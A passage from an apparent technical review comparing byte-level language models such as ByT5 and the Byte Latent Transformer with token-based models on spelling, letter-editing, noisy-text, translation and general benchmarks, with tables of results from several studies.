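| Transliteration, % of characters wrong | 20.7 | 9.8 | 16.6 | 9.6 |
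| Pronunciation, % of words wrong | 54.0 | 14.8 | 40.1 | 13.8 |
| Inflection, % correct | 66.5 | 88.3 | 78.0 | 90.9 |

Size helps mT5 on all three tasks, but not enough. The smallest ByT5 beats the largest mT5, which has 43 times as many parameters.

To test how the models handle noisy text, Xue and colleagues corrupted the input of XNLI, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They used the Large models and added noise only at test time. Randomly capitalising letters lowered mT5's accuracy by 19.2 percentage points and ByT5's by 5.9. Deleting a tenth of the characters lowered mT5's by 18.3 points and ByT5's by 11.4, though some of this loss is unavoidable because deletion removes information. Capitalising the letters and putting spaces between them, as in "A N O W L", lowered mT5's accuracy by 34.4 points and ByT5's by 24.4.

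*Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette and colleagues, 2022) tested plain spelling, which was not among these tasks, because image generators often misspell the words they draw. Each model received a word and had to write its letters separated by spaces. The researchers fine-tuned ByT5 and T5, the English-only predecessor of mT5, on words that were not in the test. PaLM, a larger token-based model from Google, got only 20 examples in its prompt. The table shows the percentage of English words each model spelled correctly.

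| Model | Most common 1% of words | Rarest half |
|---|---|---|
| T5 XXL (11 billion parameters) | 68 | 90 |
| ByT5 Base | 99 | 100 |
| ByT5 XXL | 100 | 100 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 84 | 69 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 99 | 97 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 100 | 99 |

T5 does worst on the most common words because 87% of them are single tokens. If a token did not occur in the fine-tuning words, the model learned nothing about its spelling from fine-tuning. Rare words break into smaller pieces that recur across examples.

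mT5 is the closer twin, and Liu and colleagues compared it with ByT5 in seven languages, this time training only the decoder. Averaged over the languages, mT5 rose from 27% at the Base size to 77% at XXL, while ByT5 was at 98% or 99% throughout. PaLM's largest version averaged 92% and managed only 63% in Thai. So scale can nearly remove spelling errors from a token-based model, at least in English. Liu and colleagues put the threshold for this above 100 billion parameters, although in their own figures the 62-billion model already spells 97% to 99% of English words correctly.

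For a byte-level model, this task amounts to copying the input and adding spaces, so a near-perfect score shows little more than access to the letters. In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used tasks that require rearranging the letters. They fine-tuned the smallest T5 and ByT5 models, then tested them on strings containing tokens absent from the fine-tuning examples. T5 reversed 0.25% of the strings correctly, and ByT5 reversed 99.1%. At unscrambling words ("tkneti" to "kitten"), T5 scored 2.9% and ByT5 scored 74.7%.

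These results support the removal prediction for spelling and for rearranging letters. They don't settle it for counting, which none of these studies tested.

### General understanding and generation

On ordinary language tasks, whether ByT5 or mT5 does better depends on the task and the size of the model. GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of English classification tasks. In XSum, the model summarizes a news article in one sentence. In TweetQA, it answers questions about tweets, and in DROP, it answers questions that require arithmetic on facts in a passage. TyDiQA contains questions in several languages, and the models had training examples in all of them. For XNLI, they had training examples only in English and had to apply what they learned to other languages.

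| Task | mT5 Small | ByT5 Small | mT5 XXL | ByT5 XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 75.6 | 80.5 | 90.7 | 90.1 |
| SuperGLUE | 60.2 | 67.8 | 89.2 | 88.6 |
| XSum | 6.9 | 9.1 | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| TweetQA | 54.4 | 65.7 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| DROP | 40.0 | 66.6 | 71.2 | 80.0 |
| TyDiQA | 75.9 | 82.6 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| XNLI | 67.5 | 69.1 | 85.0 | 83.7 |

The scales differ (XSum and TweetQA scores measure overlap with reference answers), but higher is always better. At the smallest size, ByT5 scores higher on every task. At the largest, mT5 scores slightly higher on English classification and XNLI, while ByT5 still scores higher on tasks where the model has to write an answer.

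Most of the gaps at XXL are about a point, and Xue and colleagues give no margins of error for them. The gap on DROP is larger and favors ByT5, perhaps because its input represents every digit separately, though nobody tested that explanation. ByT5's DROP scores are also erratic, since the XL model, with 3.7 billion parameters, scored 68.7, below the smaller Large model's 74.4. If the gain is real, it counts against the invariance prediction, because it means tokenization was impairing an ability closer to arithmetic than to spelling.

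### Bytes or redistributed parameters

Xue and colleagues suspect that ByT5 leads mT5 at small sizes because it has moved parameters from the vocabulary embeddings to the layers, a cause that would have little to do with letters. An embedding vector is used only when its token occurs in the text, whereas the parameters in the layers are used on every input. The fourth column below, calculated from figures reported by Xue and colleagues, gives the number of parameters ByT5 has outside the vocabulary as a multiple of mT5's.

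| Size | Total parameters | Share of mT5 in vocabulary | ByT5's multiple outside vocabulary | ByT5's lead on GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300 million | 85% | 6.6 | +4.9 |
| Base | 582 million | 66% | 2.9 | +2.3 |
| Large | 1.23 billion | 42% | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| XL | 3.74 billion | 27% | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| XXL | 12.9 billion | 16% | 1.2 | −0.6 |

The lead disappears as the multiple falls, as it would if the extra working parameters had produced it. *Evaluating Byte and Wordpiece Level Models for Massively Multilingual Semantic Parsing* (Nicosia and Piccinno, 2022) reports a similar reversal on the task of turning spoken-style requests in 51 languages into commands for a machine. With training examples only in English, ByT5 was ahead at the Base size (33.5% of commands exactly right, against 17.7%) and mT5 was ahead at XXL (50.2% against 38.3%). But with examples in every language, ByT5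 was ahead at XXL too, by 68.7% to 63.3%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Tay, Tran and colleagues (2021) ran a better test in *Charformer*. They trained a byte-level T5 on English without widening its layers, so it had no extra parameters. It averaged 81.5 on GLUE, compared with 84.3 for the token-based T5. So for English classification at this size, switching to bytes seems to lower scores by a few points, which ByT5's wider layers more than made up for. The byte-level model had again seen less text, which may explain part of the drop.

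Xue and colleagues also trained two pairs of models that isolate the change from tokens to bytes better than the main comparison does. The models in each pair have the same number of layers and the same layer width, though the token-based model has additional parameters for its vocabulary.

| Encoder and decoder layers | Input | XNLI | TyDiQA | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 and 24 | tokens | 81.1 | 85.3 | 10.1 |
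| 24 and 24 | bytes | 75.4 | 83.0 | 7.1 |
| 36 and 12 | tokens | 81.5 | 87.1 | 10.8 |
| 36 and 12 | bytes | 78.3 | 87.8 | 12.3 |

Switching to bytes lowers all three scores when the encoder and decoder are equally deep, but lowers one and raises two when the encoder is deeper. Xue and colleagues suggest that the encoder has to make up for the missing embedding table by learning which strings of letters form which words. A token-based model gets that grouping from its tokenizer and gains much less from the extra depth. This is evidence that the tokenizer helps a model recognise words, and that a byte-level model needs capacity elsewhere to replace it.

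Redistribution can't explain the results on spelling and pronunciation, because the largest mT5 performs worse than the smallest ByT5 despite having some 36 times as many parameters outside its vocabulary as that ByT5 has in total. *ByT5 model for massively multilingual grapheme-to-phoneme conversion* (2022) reports that even tiny byte-level models with no pretraining predicted pronunciations better than the smallest mT5, which was pretrained and had more than ten times their parameters.

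Translation doesn't fit the explanation well either. Edman, Sarti and colleagues (2023), in *Are Character-level Translations Worth the Wait?*, fine-tuned mT5 and ByT5 at the three smaller sizes and expected the widest gap at the smallest, but found it at the Large size. There, ByT5 led by up to 10 points on a measure of overlap with reference translations after training on 400 sentence pairs. When ByT5 did better overall, it was also better at rare words and at words spelled alike in both languages. With 250,000 pairs or more, it kept a lead of one to two points on that measure, but the two models differed little on a second, learned measure of quality.

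### Equal averages and different errors

In *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models*, Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024) trained probes on the internal representations of the Base models to recover grammatical features of words, such as tense and case, in 17 languages. Average accuracy was almost the same (82.6% for mT5 and 82.9% for ByT5), though ByT5 reached that level in later layers. However, ByT5 was more accurate in Hindi (87.5% against 67.8%), and mT5 was more accurate in Turkish (94.8% against 83.7%). The small test sets, with 200 examples per task, are unlikely to explain gaps this large on their own. But the study has no baseline from a second mT5 trained from a different random start.

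The models can also make different kinds of errors. In one of Huang and colleagues' puzzles, the model had to find a word that was hidden backwards in a string of letters and fitted a given definition. On the hardest version, ByT5 scored 57.5% and T5 scored 64.1%. ByT5's answers were in the string 99.7% of the time but fitted the definition only 57.7% of the time. For T5, both figures were about 68%. So nearly all of ByT5's wrong answers were in the string but did not fit the definition, while most of T5's wrong answers met neither condition.

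Overall, ByT5's answers matched the letters more often than T5's and the meaning less often, but T5 is not ByT5's twin. T5 was trained only on English, and Liu and colleagues estimate that ByT5 was trained on about 70 times less English. They mention this as a possible reason why their image generators followed prompts less closely with ByT5 as the text encoder, such as drawing a yellow banana when given a prompt for a red one. Huang and colleagues also fed single letters to T5 itself, and its answers shifted in the same direction (99.8% were in the string and 42.9% fit the definition). The difference in training languages therefore doesn't fully explain the results, although T5 had no pretraining on text split into single letters.

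The strict form of the invariance prediction fails on this evidence. Changing the input format changed which languages and tasks a model was good at, and how much depth it needed. However, the differences in general ability are small at the largest size, and ByT5 was trained on less text than mT5, which could explain some of its losses. There is also some evidence of convergence. Edman and colleagues traced which parts of the source sentence ByT5 relied on while translating and found patterns at the level of whole words, so the model seems to form word-like units without being given them. None of the tests measured values or refusals.

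### From fine-tuned models to generative ones

ByT5 did not replace token-based models. It took 6.4 to 9.5 times as long as mT5 to answer on XNLI and 3.7 to 6.4 times as long to produce summaries. It remains a reference point for languages with little data, and *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul--English* (2026) describes it as particularly well suited to them.

The results have limited implications for the chatbots in which people notice miscounted letters. Fine-tuning gives a model thousands of examples of one task, so the scores measure what it can learn to do with its input. A chatbot has to do the same task on request, among countless others. T5's spelling failures are more informative because they persisted even after fine-tuning, but ByT5's successes are less so. A byte-level chatbot could receive every letter as input and still produce a familiar answer without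 using them, as the token-based models in the previous section seemed to do.

The other difference is that most current chatbots have no separate encoder. A single stack of layers processes the prompt and generates the answer from left to right. ByT5's good results on general tasks depended on a deep encoder that could process a whole word, including its later letters, before the decoder produced any output. A version with an encoder and decoder of equal depth did worse than mT5 on all three tasks. A flat byte model with a single stack has to recognise words and predict the next byte in the same layers, so it may not match token-based models as closely as ByT5 matched mT5.

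## The Byte Latent Transformer compared with Llama 3

ByT5 left open whether a byte-level model can match a token-based one at continuing a text from left to right, as current chatbots do. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested this in *Byte Latent Transformer*. They compared the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), a patch model with 8 billion parameters, with a token-based model that has the architecture and tokenizer of Llama 3. They trained both from scratch with the same amount of computation on the same text, about a trillion tokens or 4.5 trillion bytes. This baseline is separate from Meta's released Llama 3.1, which they also tested and which was trained on about 16 times as much text.

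### How BLT divides and processes text

BLT relies on a separate byte-level language model, with only 100 million parameters, to decide where patches begin. At each position i, this small model estimates how probable each of the 256 byte values is, given the bytes before it. Its uncertainty is the entropy of that estimate,

H(xᵢ) = −Σᵥ p(xᵢ = v) · log p(xᵢ = v),

where the sum runs over all byte values v. The entropy is zero if the small model is certain of the next byte, and highest if all 256 values seem equally likely. In the simplest version of BLT, a new patch starts wherever the entropy exceeds a fixed threshold.

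Pagnoni and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence that ends "a fantasy epic by George R.R. Martin." Before the name, the small model cannot predict the next letter, so a patch starts at "G". The entropy is still high at the following letter, so "G" becomes a patch by itself and "e" starts another. The rest of the name is easy to predict, so the second patch contains all 17 bytes of "eorge R.R. Martin".

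Three networks then process the patches. The local encoder, which pools the bytes of each patch into one vector, has a single layer in the 8-billion-parameter model. The large network, a transformer with 32 layers and 6.4 billion parameters, runs once for "G" and once for the other 17 bytes. The local decoder has six layers and writes the bytes one at a time. It uses the large network's output for "G" to write "e", "o", "r" and so on to the end of the name. During generation, the small model's entropy determines when a patch ends and the large network runs again. The decoder also receives the encoder's vectors for single bytes, so it has access to individual letters even though the large network works on whole patches.

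The encoder also adds to each byte's vector a learned vector for every string of three to eight bytes that ends at that byte. At the "y" of "berry", these include vectors for "rry", "erry" and "berry". A formula assigns each string to one of several hundred thousand slots in a table, so unrelated strings sometimes share a vector. These vectors clearly helped in experiments with smaller models, and Pagnoni and colleagues call them vital for matching token-based models. They give BLT one advantage of a token vocabulary, a ready-made vector for a familiar chunk, while keeping the individual letters.

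Choosing patches by entropy creates a new quirk. A phrase that has already occurred is easy to predict, so it falls into fewer patches and gets less computation from the large network. In one exam prompt, the words "10 times, with an rms deviation of about" were split into many patches the first time but only a few the next three times. This saves computation but may be undesirable when the model has to reason through a question. For their main model, Pagnoni and colleagues therefore reset the small model's context at every new line. They also start a patch where the entropy rises sharply from one byte to the next, instead of where it exceeds a fixed level.

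### General benchmarks at equal training compute

Five of the seven benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. The two ARC sets, one easy and one harder, contain school science questions. HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text, PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and MMLU covers exam questions from many subjects. In MBPP and HumanEval, the model writes short Python programs. The table shows the percentage correct for the baseline and for three versions of BLT that differ in where patches start.

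| Benchmark | Llama 3 baseline | BLT, rise in entropy | BLT, fixed threshold | BLT, after spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy | 77.6 | 79.6 | 76.4 | 75.4 |
| ARC, challenge | 53.3 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 49.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.4 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 80.7 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 81.1 |
| MMLU | 58.1 | 57.4 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MBPP | 40.2 | 41.8 | 42.2 | 37.6 |
| HumanEval | 31.1 | 35.4 | 29.3 | 27.4 |
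| Average | 60.0 | 61.1 | 59.7 | 58.0 |

The main version leads the baseline by 1.1 points on average, and HumanEval accounts for more than half of that lead. The HumanEval gap is 4.3 points, or seven programs, which is within the margin of error for a test of 164 problems. The lead also depends on the patching rule, since the fixed-threshold variant averages slightly less than the baseline. That variant appears in the 2025 ACL paper but not in the preprint by Pagnoni and colleagues (2024). The main version's figures are the same in both.

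Models trained with the same amount of compute can use different amounts per answer. For testing, the researchers lowered the main version's entropy threshold from 0.6 to 0.1, so that patches start more often. This improved the scores but also made the large network run more often.

A second measure, bits per byte, shows how well each model predicts ordinary text:

bits per byte = L / (n · ln 2)

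Here p is the probability the model gave to the symbol that came next, L is the sum of −ln p over all the symbols in a text, and n is the length of the text in bytes. Lower is better. Dividing by bytes makes the result comparable between models with different symbols, since a token-based model makes fewer but harder predictions. In pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, BLT matched or slightly beat its token-based counterpart.

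So the invariance prediction holds to within about a point for average ability, and unlike ByT5, BLT has no deep encoder that reads ahead. But some small differences recurred in two shorter training runs on other text. BLT again led on HellaSwag (by 1.0 and 1.4 points) and trailed on the harder ARC questions (by 1.6 and 2.2 points), although the baseline may have been the same model both times. Its programming lead did not recur in the shorter run that included programming, where it scored 7.3% on HumanEval and the baseline scored 9.2%.

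### Letter tasks on CUTE

Edman and colleagues did not test byte-level or character-level models on CUTE, their 2024 benchmark, because they knew of none that had been fine-tuned to follow instructions. They expected such a model to do well. BLT was not fine-tuned for instructions either, but its developers ran it on CUTE with worked examples in the prompt. It averaged 54.1%, compared with 27.5% for the baseline.

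| Task | Letters: Llama 3 baseline | Letters: BLT | Words: Llama 3 baseline | Words: BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 1.1 | 99.9 | | |
| Inverse spelling | 30.1 | 99.9 | | |
| Contains | 0.0 | 55.9 | 55.1 | 73.5 |
| Closer in spelling / in meaning | 43.1 | 52.4 | 65.0 | 90.5 |
| Insertion | 7.5 | 7.6 | 33.5 | 31.2 |
| Deletion | 34.6 | 35.9 | 75.5 | 56.1 |
| Substitution | 0.4 | 48.7 | 16.4 | 72.8 |
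| Swapping | 2.6 | 11.5 | 20.1 | 21.0 |

The baseline's 0.0% on "contains" means that it hardly ever gave an answer the scoring program recognised. Ignorance of letters cannot explain the score, because guessing would give about 50%. CUTE's scoring is so strict about form that it counts "H-E-L-L-O" as wrong when the expected answer is "h e l l o". Multiple-choice questions in the general benchmarks avoid this problem because the researchers compare the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers.

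Llama 3.1's scores are further evidence of a format failure. It scored 0.0% on "contains" with letters and on both similarity tasks when Pagnoni and colleagues tested it. But when Edman and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B for EXECUTE, it scored 67.1% on "contains" with letters and spelled 99.8% of words correctly. Fine-tuning may explain the difference, since Edman and colleagues used models tuned to follow instructions. Pagnoni and colleagues used the same prompts for every model and acknowledge that better prompts might help token-based models.

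The baseline's 1.1% on spelling probably has the same cause. If it could spell as well as BLT in both directions and guessed on "contains", its average would be 43.1%, and BLT's lead would shrink from 26.6 points to 11. About two-thirds of those 11 points come from the two substitution tasks, where the baseline may also have had trouble with the prompt. In the published examples, it answers one substitution question with only a dash and another by copying the sentence unchanged.

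BLT's own scores are more informative. It can write out the letters of nearly any common word, yet it inserts a letter correctly in only 7.6% of words, swaps two letters correctly in 11.5% and deletes a letter correctly in 35.9%. It scores about the same as the baseline on insertion and deletion. It scores 55.9% on "contains", which is not far above chance, and 52.4% on similarity in spelling, which may be no better than guessing. The removal prediction therefore holds for spelling, which most token-based models can already do when properly prompted, but fails for most of the tasks those models do badly. BLT may still edit letters badly because its large network works on patches.

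Edman and colleagues interpreted the gap between letter tasks and matching word tasks as a sign that models lack full knowledge of what is in their tokens. BLT also has a gap on every pair of tasks, from 9.5 points for swapping to 38.1 for similarity. So either the gap is an unreliable sign of missing letters, or giving a model letters as input is not enough to make them usable. On the five letter tasks other than spelling and similarity, BLT averages 31.9%, compared with 33.7% for Llama 3.1 8B in EXECUTE. The comparison is not fair because the two models differ in training text and probably in fine-tuning, but it makes it hard to attribute the doubled overall score to bytes.

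Two of the word tasks are relevant to the invariance prediction. BLT chose the word closer in meaning 90.5% of the time, and the baseline did so 65% of the time. The gap is again more likely to have arisen because some of the baseline's answers were in the wrong form than because reading bytes improved the model's grasp of word meaning. BLT's result is ordinary for the token-based models that Edman and colleagues tested, while the baseline's is unusually low.

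The result for deleting words is harder to dismiss, because the baseline scored 75.5% and so evidently handled the prompt. BLT scored 56.1%. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that manipulating whole words might not be straightforward for a byte-level model. If so, changing the input format, which was meant to affect only spelling, has made an operation on words less reliable, contrary to the invariance prediction. The evidence is limited to one task, though, and BLT is only 2.3 points behind on inserting words.

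### Misspelled text, pronunciation and translation

To test robustness, Pagnoni and colleagues corrupted HellaSwag with five kinds of noise. They applied each kind to the opening text, to the possible continuations, and to both, then averaged the results.

| Noise | Llama 3 baseline | BLT | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 77.3 | 76.5 |
| Random capitals | 55.3 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
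| A fifth of characters repeated | 57.0 | 66.6 | 61.5 |
| A tenth of characters deleted | 53.8 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| Capitals with spaces between them | 45.6 | 57.9 | 61.3 |

Both versions of the paper give average scores on noisy text of 64.3% for BLT and 56.9% for the baseline. However, BLT's five scores average 65.1%, which fits the 8-point lead reported in the paper's text. The 64.3% may be a copying error, since it is also Llama 3.1's average.

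BLT does better than the baseline with every kind of noise, as ByT5 did compared with mT5. But noise still lowers its score by 15.5 points on average, compared with 22.2 for the baseline, so switching to bytes removed only about 30% of the loss. Even random capitals, which remove no information, lower BLT's score by 15 points. One reason may be that UTF-8 encodes "a" as 97 and "A" as 65, and a network has to learn from text that these stand for the same letter.

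Pagnoni and colleagues conclude that a token-based model cannot easily acquire awareness of bytes by training on more data. Their noise results only weakly support this, because Llama 3.1, which uses a tokenizer, comes within a point of BLT's average and beats it on spaced-out capitals. Sensitivity to misspelling seems to depend on the input format and the amount of training text.

The pronunciation results suggest the same. Given five examples, BLT correctly converted 13.0% of words to phonetic symbols, compared with 11.8% for the baseline and 18.9% for Llama 3.1. After fine-tuning, by contrast, ByT5 did far better than mT5 at pronunciation. The tests differ, but access to the letters seems to be a large advantage only once a model has had enough training on the task.

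Outside spelling tasks, the differences were larger in translation than on the general benchmarks. In 21 languages with less training text, BLT averaged 9.8 on a standard measure of overlap with reference translations into English, compared with 7.6 for the baseline. The lead was widest for Bengali (12.7 against 4.7) and Georgian (7.4 against 1.7). Llama 3's tokenizer probably splits text in these scripts into very small pieces, as tokenizers do with Amharic, so BLT's advantage may come from grouping the bytes into longer patches rather than from access to the characters. BLT was worse at translating from English into some widely used languages, including Vietnamese (23.7 against 28.4) and Thai (7.7 against 10.5). These results show that the input format can noticeably change which languages a model handles well.

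### Other patch models

Two other groups trained patch models from scratch in 2025 and also found that they had similar general ability to token-based models and greater robustness. Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*, divide text at spaces, so each patch is a word. English text has about 69% as many words as tokens, so their model's large network can have 9.2 billion parameters for the same computation as a token-based model with 7.0 billion.

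At this size, the two models had equal averages, with the word-based model scoring higher on nine of 17 tests and the token-based model on eight. Their abilities again differed somewhat, though. At all three sizes the researchers tried, the word-based model did better on Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, and worse on both sets of ARC questions and on PIQA. BLT also trailed on the harder ARC questions, so this may be a common weakness of patch models, although the gaps are only one to three points.

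Neitemeier and colleagues also found that corrupted prompts harmed their word-based model less than the token-based one. Putting the prompt in capitals, for example, lowered the token-based model's accuracy about three times as much. Another prompt, "Unce upon a ti", stopped in the middle of a word and showed a quirk that the letter tests don't detect. The word-based model continued with "me, there was" and the token-based one with "ime, there was". A tokenizer encodes an unfinished word differently from the same letters inside the finished word, so the model has to continue from a sequence that was rare in training. A model that writes letters can add the missing ones. This kind of case supports the removal prediction most clearly, but the evidence here is a few selected examples.

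*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) presents H-Net, which learns its patch boundaries together with the rest of the network. It compares the vectors of neighbouring bytes and starts a new patch where they differ enough. Trained without tokens, it forms patches of 4.5 to 5 bytes, about the length of an English token. At sizes above 1 billion parameters, it matches a token-based transformer given equal text and computation. A version that groups the patches a second time matches a token-based model twice its size. Hwang and colleagues also report much greater robustness on noisy HellaSwag and a rise from 59.9 to 66.3 on a Chinese reasoning test.

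These gains would count against invariance if the input format had caused them, but part of H-Net's lead may come from its architecture. Its encoder and decoder also use a different type of layer, which Hwang and colleagues found works better than transformer layers even when the input units are larger than bytes. This doubt applies less to H-Net's learned patch length. Like the extra depth that ByT5 needed in its encoder, the patch length suggests that a model has some use for units of roughly a token's length, whether or not a tokenizer provides them.

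None of these designs solves the problem that slowed ByT5 down. BLT's decoder still generates one byte at a time, and each step requires loading the decoder's weights from memory. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) presents faster methods, tested on translation and programming with models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. In the fastest, the decoder fills in a whole block of missing bytes in a few steps. This reduces estimated memory traffic by up to 92%, with some loss of quality. In another method, the small decoder continues past the end of a patch, then the full model checks the draft and discards everything from the first wrong byte. This reduces estimated traffic by up to 77%, and the output is identical to ordinary BLT's when the model always chooses the most probable byte.

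## Byte models with and without patches

The Byte Latent Transformer receives every letter of its input but inserts a letter correctly in only 7.6% of words. Its large network works on patches, which are groups of bytes, and may therefore be unable to access single letters. Or the model may never have been trained on such edits. Two studies help separate these explanations. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, trained small byte-level models that group bytes in different layers and to different degrees. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, compared byte models without patches to token-based models at five sizes.

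### Choosing which layers work on single bytes

A transformer layer has two parts. Attention lets each position in the text take in information from other positions, and the feed-forward part then processes each position by itself. Edman and Fraser set each part to work either on every byte or on only one position per word. A word-level part changes the vector at that one position and leaves the vectors of the other bytes unchanged. The model uses spaces to divide the text into words, as in Slagle's *SpaceByte*, a byte-level model with larger layers inserted in the middle. The first and last layers of every model work fully on bytes, so that the network can take in and output each letter.

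The smaller models have 12 layers and about 100 million parameters, and were trained on a billion words of general text. The larger ones have 24 layers and about 400 million parameters, and were trained on four billion words. At each depth, the reference is a token-based model that uses the tokenizer of Olmo 2, an open model.

Edman and Fraser then continued the training with CUTE-style exercises taken from Minixhofer and colleagues. They used 500 exercises for each of 12 tasks, leaving out the two similarity tasks because no exercises exist for them. The "pure" set contains only exercises, so training on it gives an estimate of the best a model can do. The "diluted" set is 1% exercises and 99% ordinary text, which is closer to how the exercises would appear in a general-purpose model's training data.

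### Letter editing in the 12-layer models

The table lists the layers from input to output and gives scores in percent. The general average covers three tests from earlier comparisons: the easy ARC questions, PIQA and Lambada.

| Layers | Pure CUTE | Diluted CUTE | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 byte (flat) | 94.0 | 31.2 | 41.2 |
| 1 byte, 6 word, 5 byte | 78.5 | 23.0 | 37.7 |
| 5 byte, 6 word, 1 byte | 16.6 | 27.4 | 40.5 |
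| 2 byte, 8 word, 2 byte | 27.1 | 14.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 byte, 10 word, 1 byte | 0.0 | 0.2 | 39.8 |
| Token-based | 35.5 | 23.1 | 42.4 |

After pure training, the flat model does nearly all the tasks correctly, and the token-based model does about a third of them correctly. The most patch-heavy model scores zero, evidently because it failed to learn even the form of the answers. Ignorance of letters alone can't explain that score, or the Llama 3 baseline's zero on "contains".

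Scores on individual tasks also suggest that the trouble extends to words. After pure training, the model with eight word-level layers inserted letters correctly in 76.1% of words but never inserted a word correctly into a sentence. Its low average therefore comes largely from the word tasks. Edman and Fraser suspect that a byte-level model has to treat a word edit as a series of byte edits, in which case patches would interfere with both kinds of edit. That could also be why the Byte Latent Transformer did worse than its token-based baseline at deleting words.

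The models' general averages are within five points of each other, while their pure scores range from 0 to 94. Among these models, then, skill at editing letters is almost unrelated to general ability, as we would expect under the peripheral-quirk hypothesis. The evidence is thin because models this small do little better than guessing on some tests. On PIQA, for example, they score about 62%, where guessing gives 50%.

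The two models also had slightly different strengths, which the averages don't show. The token-based model did better than the flat one on ARC (45.7% against 42.0%) and PIQA (65.8% against 61.7%), but worse on Lambada (15.8% against 19.8%). Neitemeier and colleagues found the same pattern in their much larger patch models, so it probably isn't due to chance in one training run.

### Mixed training in the 24-layer models

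With more layers and more text, nearly all the patch models learn the exercises when they see nothing else. Differences remain after diluted training.

| Layers | Pure CUTE | Diluted CUTE | Training speed (flat = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 byte (flat) | 97.5 | 55.8 | 1.00 |
| 11 byte, 12 word, 1 byte | 91.7 | 51.2 | 1.51 |
| 12 byte and 12 word, interleaved | 95.9 | 43.1 | 1.51 |
| 6 byte, 12 word, 6 byte | 94.3 | 40.7 | 1.51 |
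| 1 byte, 12 word, 11 byte | 96.3 | 30.5 | 1.51 |
| 3 byte, 18 word, 3 byte | 91.6 | 26.4 | 2.04 |
| 1 byte, 18 word, 5 byte | 92.0 | 17.8 | 2.04 |
| Token-based | 46.4 | 33.1 | 3.21 |

Three patch models score below the token-based model on diluted CUTE. The lowest-scoring one has a single byte-level layer before its 18 word-level layers, the arrangement most like the Byte Latent Transformer's. So reading bytes doesn't guarantee that a model will handle letters better than one that never receives them. On the three general tests, the lowest-scoring patch model averages about 46%, the same as the flat model.

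Edman and Fraser conclude that the hierarchical design itself limits a model's understanding of characters. Their pure scores support a weaker conclusion, that patches seem to make letter editing harder to learn from a small share of the training material. A patch model that reaches 92% has access to the letters and can edit them, while the token-based model, given the same exercises, reaches only 46.4%. The Byte Latent Transformer had no such exercises, so its failure may be due as much to lack of practice as to its patches.

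The flat model also needs training on these tasks. After diluted training, it inserted letters correctly in only 33.6% of words and swapped them correctly in 25.3%. Llama 3.3 scored above 90% on Amharic, which its tokenizer splits into pieces, but it has 70 billion parameters.

A flat model also spends more computation on each word than a patch model of the same depth, but this may not fully explain its lead. The 12-layer flat model used roughly an eighth of the computation of the two 24-layer models with 18 word-level layers in the table, yet its two CUTE scores average 62.6%, compared with 59.0% and 54.9% for those models.

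The position of the word-level layers also matters. With 12 of them, the diluted score is lowest when they come early, higher in the middle and highest when they come late. (The full results in the paper's appendix seem to swap the diluted scores of the late and interleaved models, but this order holds either way.) After pure training, by contrast, the 12-layer models did best with byte-level layers near the output. Edman and Fraser suggest that late layers handle the task, so a model with only letter tasks to do benefits from having bytes there.

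### Why attention on bytes matters most

Edman and Fraser then tested whether letter editing depends on a layer's attention or its feed-forward parts. They returned to the 12-layer model with ten word-level layers, which had scored 0.0% on pure CUTE and 0.2% on diluted CUTE. Switching only the attention in those ten layers back to bytes raised the scores to 64.0% and 23.9%. Switching only the feed-forward parts back gave 1.4% and 3.8%.

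This is unsurprising, because only attention moves information between positions. Suppose a model has to swap "t" and "r" in "there". To write the first letter of the answer, it must fetch the "r" from the fourth position of the original word. If attention in most layers operates on one position per word, the model can look up a particular letter only in the first and last layers. More feed-forward processing of each byte doesn't help, because it can't move the "r" to the position where the model needs it.

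The remedy removes most of the training speed gained by using patches. The version with byte-level attention trains 1.31 times as fast as the flat model, compared with 2.17 times for the version that works on words throughout its ten middle layers. Edman and Fraser recommend that developers who want some of the speed interleave byte-level and word-level layers.

All of these models are small and trained only on English, and the researchers caution that some patch models might catch up with the flat one at larger scale.

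### Flat byte models up to 3 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues compared larger models, with about 200 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, the byte-level and token-based models have the same number of layers and layer width. The tokenizer has 49,152 entries and averages 4.56 bytes per token.

The byte-level models have no patches, but two features help them group bytes. Like the Byte Latent Transformer, they add learned vectors for strings of neighbouring bytes to the input, here strings of five to eight bytes. For the first 30% of training, they also process averages of four neighbouring bytes at a time, much like the models Gigant and colleagues used to imitate the faster reading that tokens allow. After that, they process every byte in every layer.

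On CUTE, the byte-level models score between 99.2% and 99.9%, while the token-based models rise with size from 69.9% to 80.8%. Both kinds of model were fine-tuned on a mixture that included "CUTE-style tasks", so practice alone can't explain the difference between them. Because of this fine-tuning, the scores measure what a model can learn to do with letters, as the pure scores of Edman and Fraser do. They are not comparable with the Byte Latent Transformer's 54.1%, which it reached with only worked examples in its prompt.

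The averages understate that difference, because they include word tasks and tasks on random strings of letters, which token-based models do well. In percent:

| Task | Tokens, 200M | Bytes, 200M | Tokens, 3B | Bytes, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 51.7 | 99.8 | 81.8 | 100.0 |
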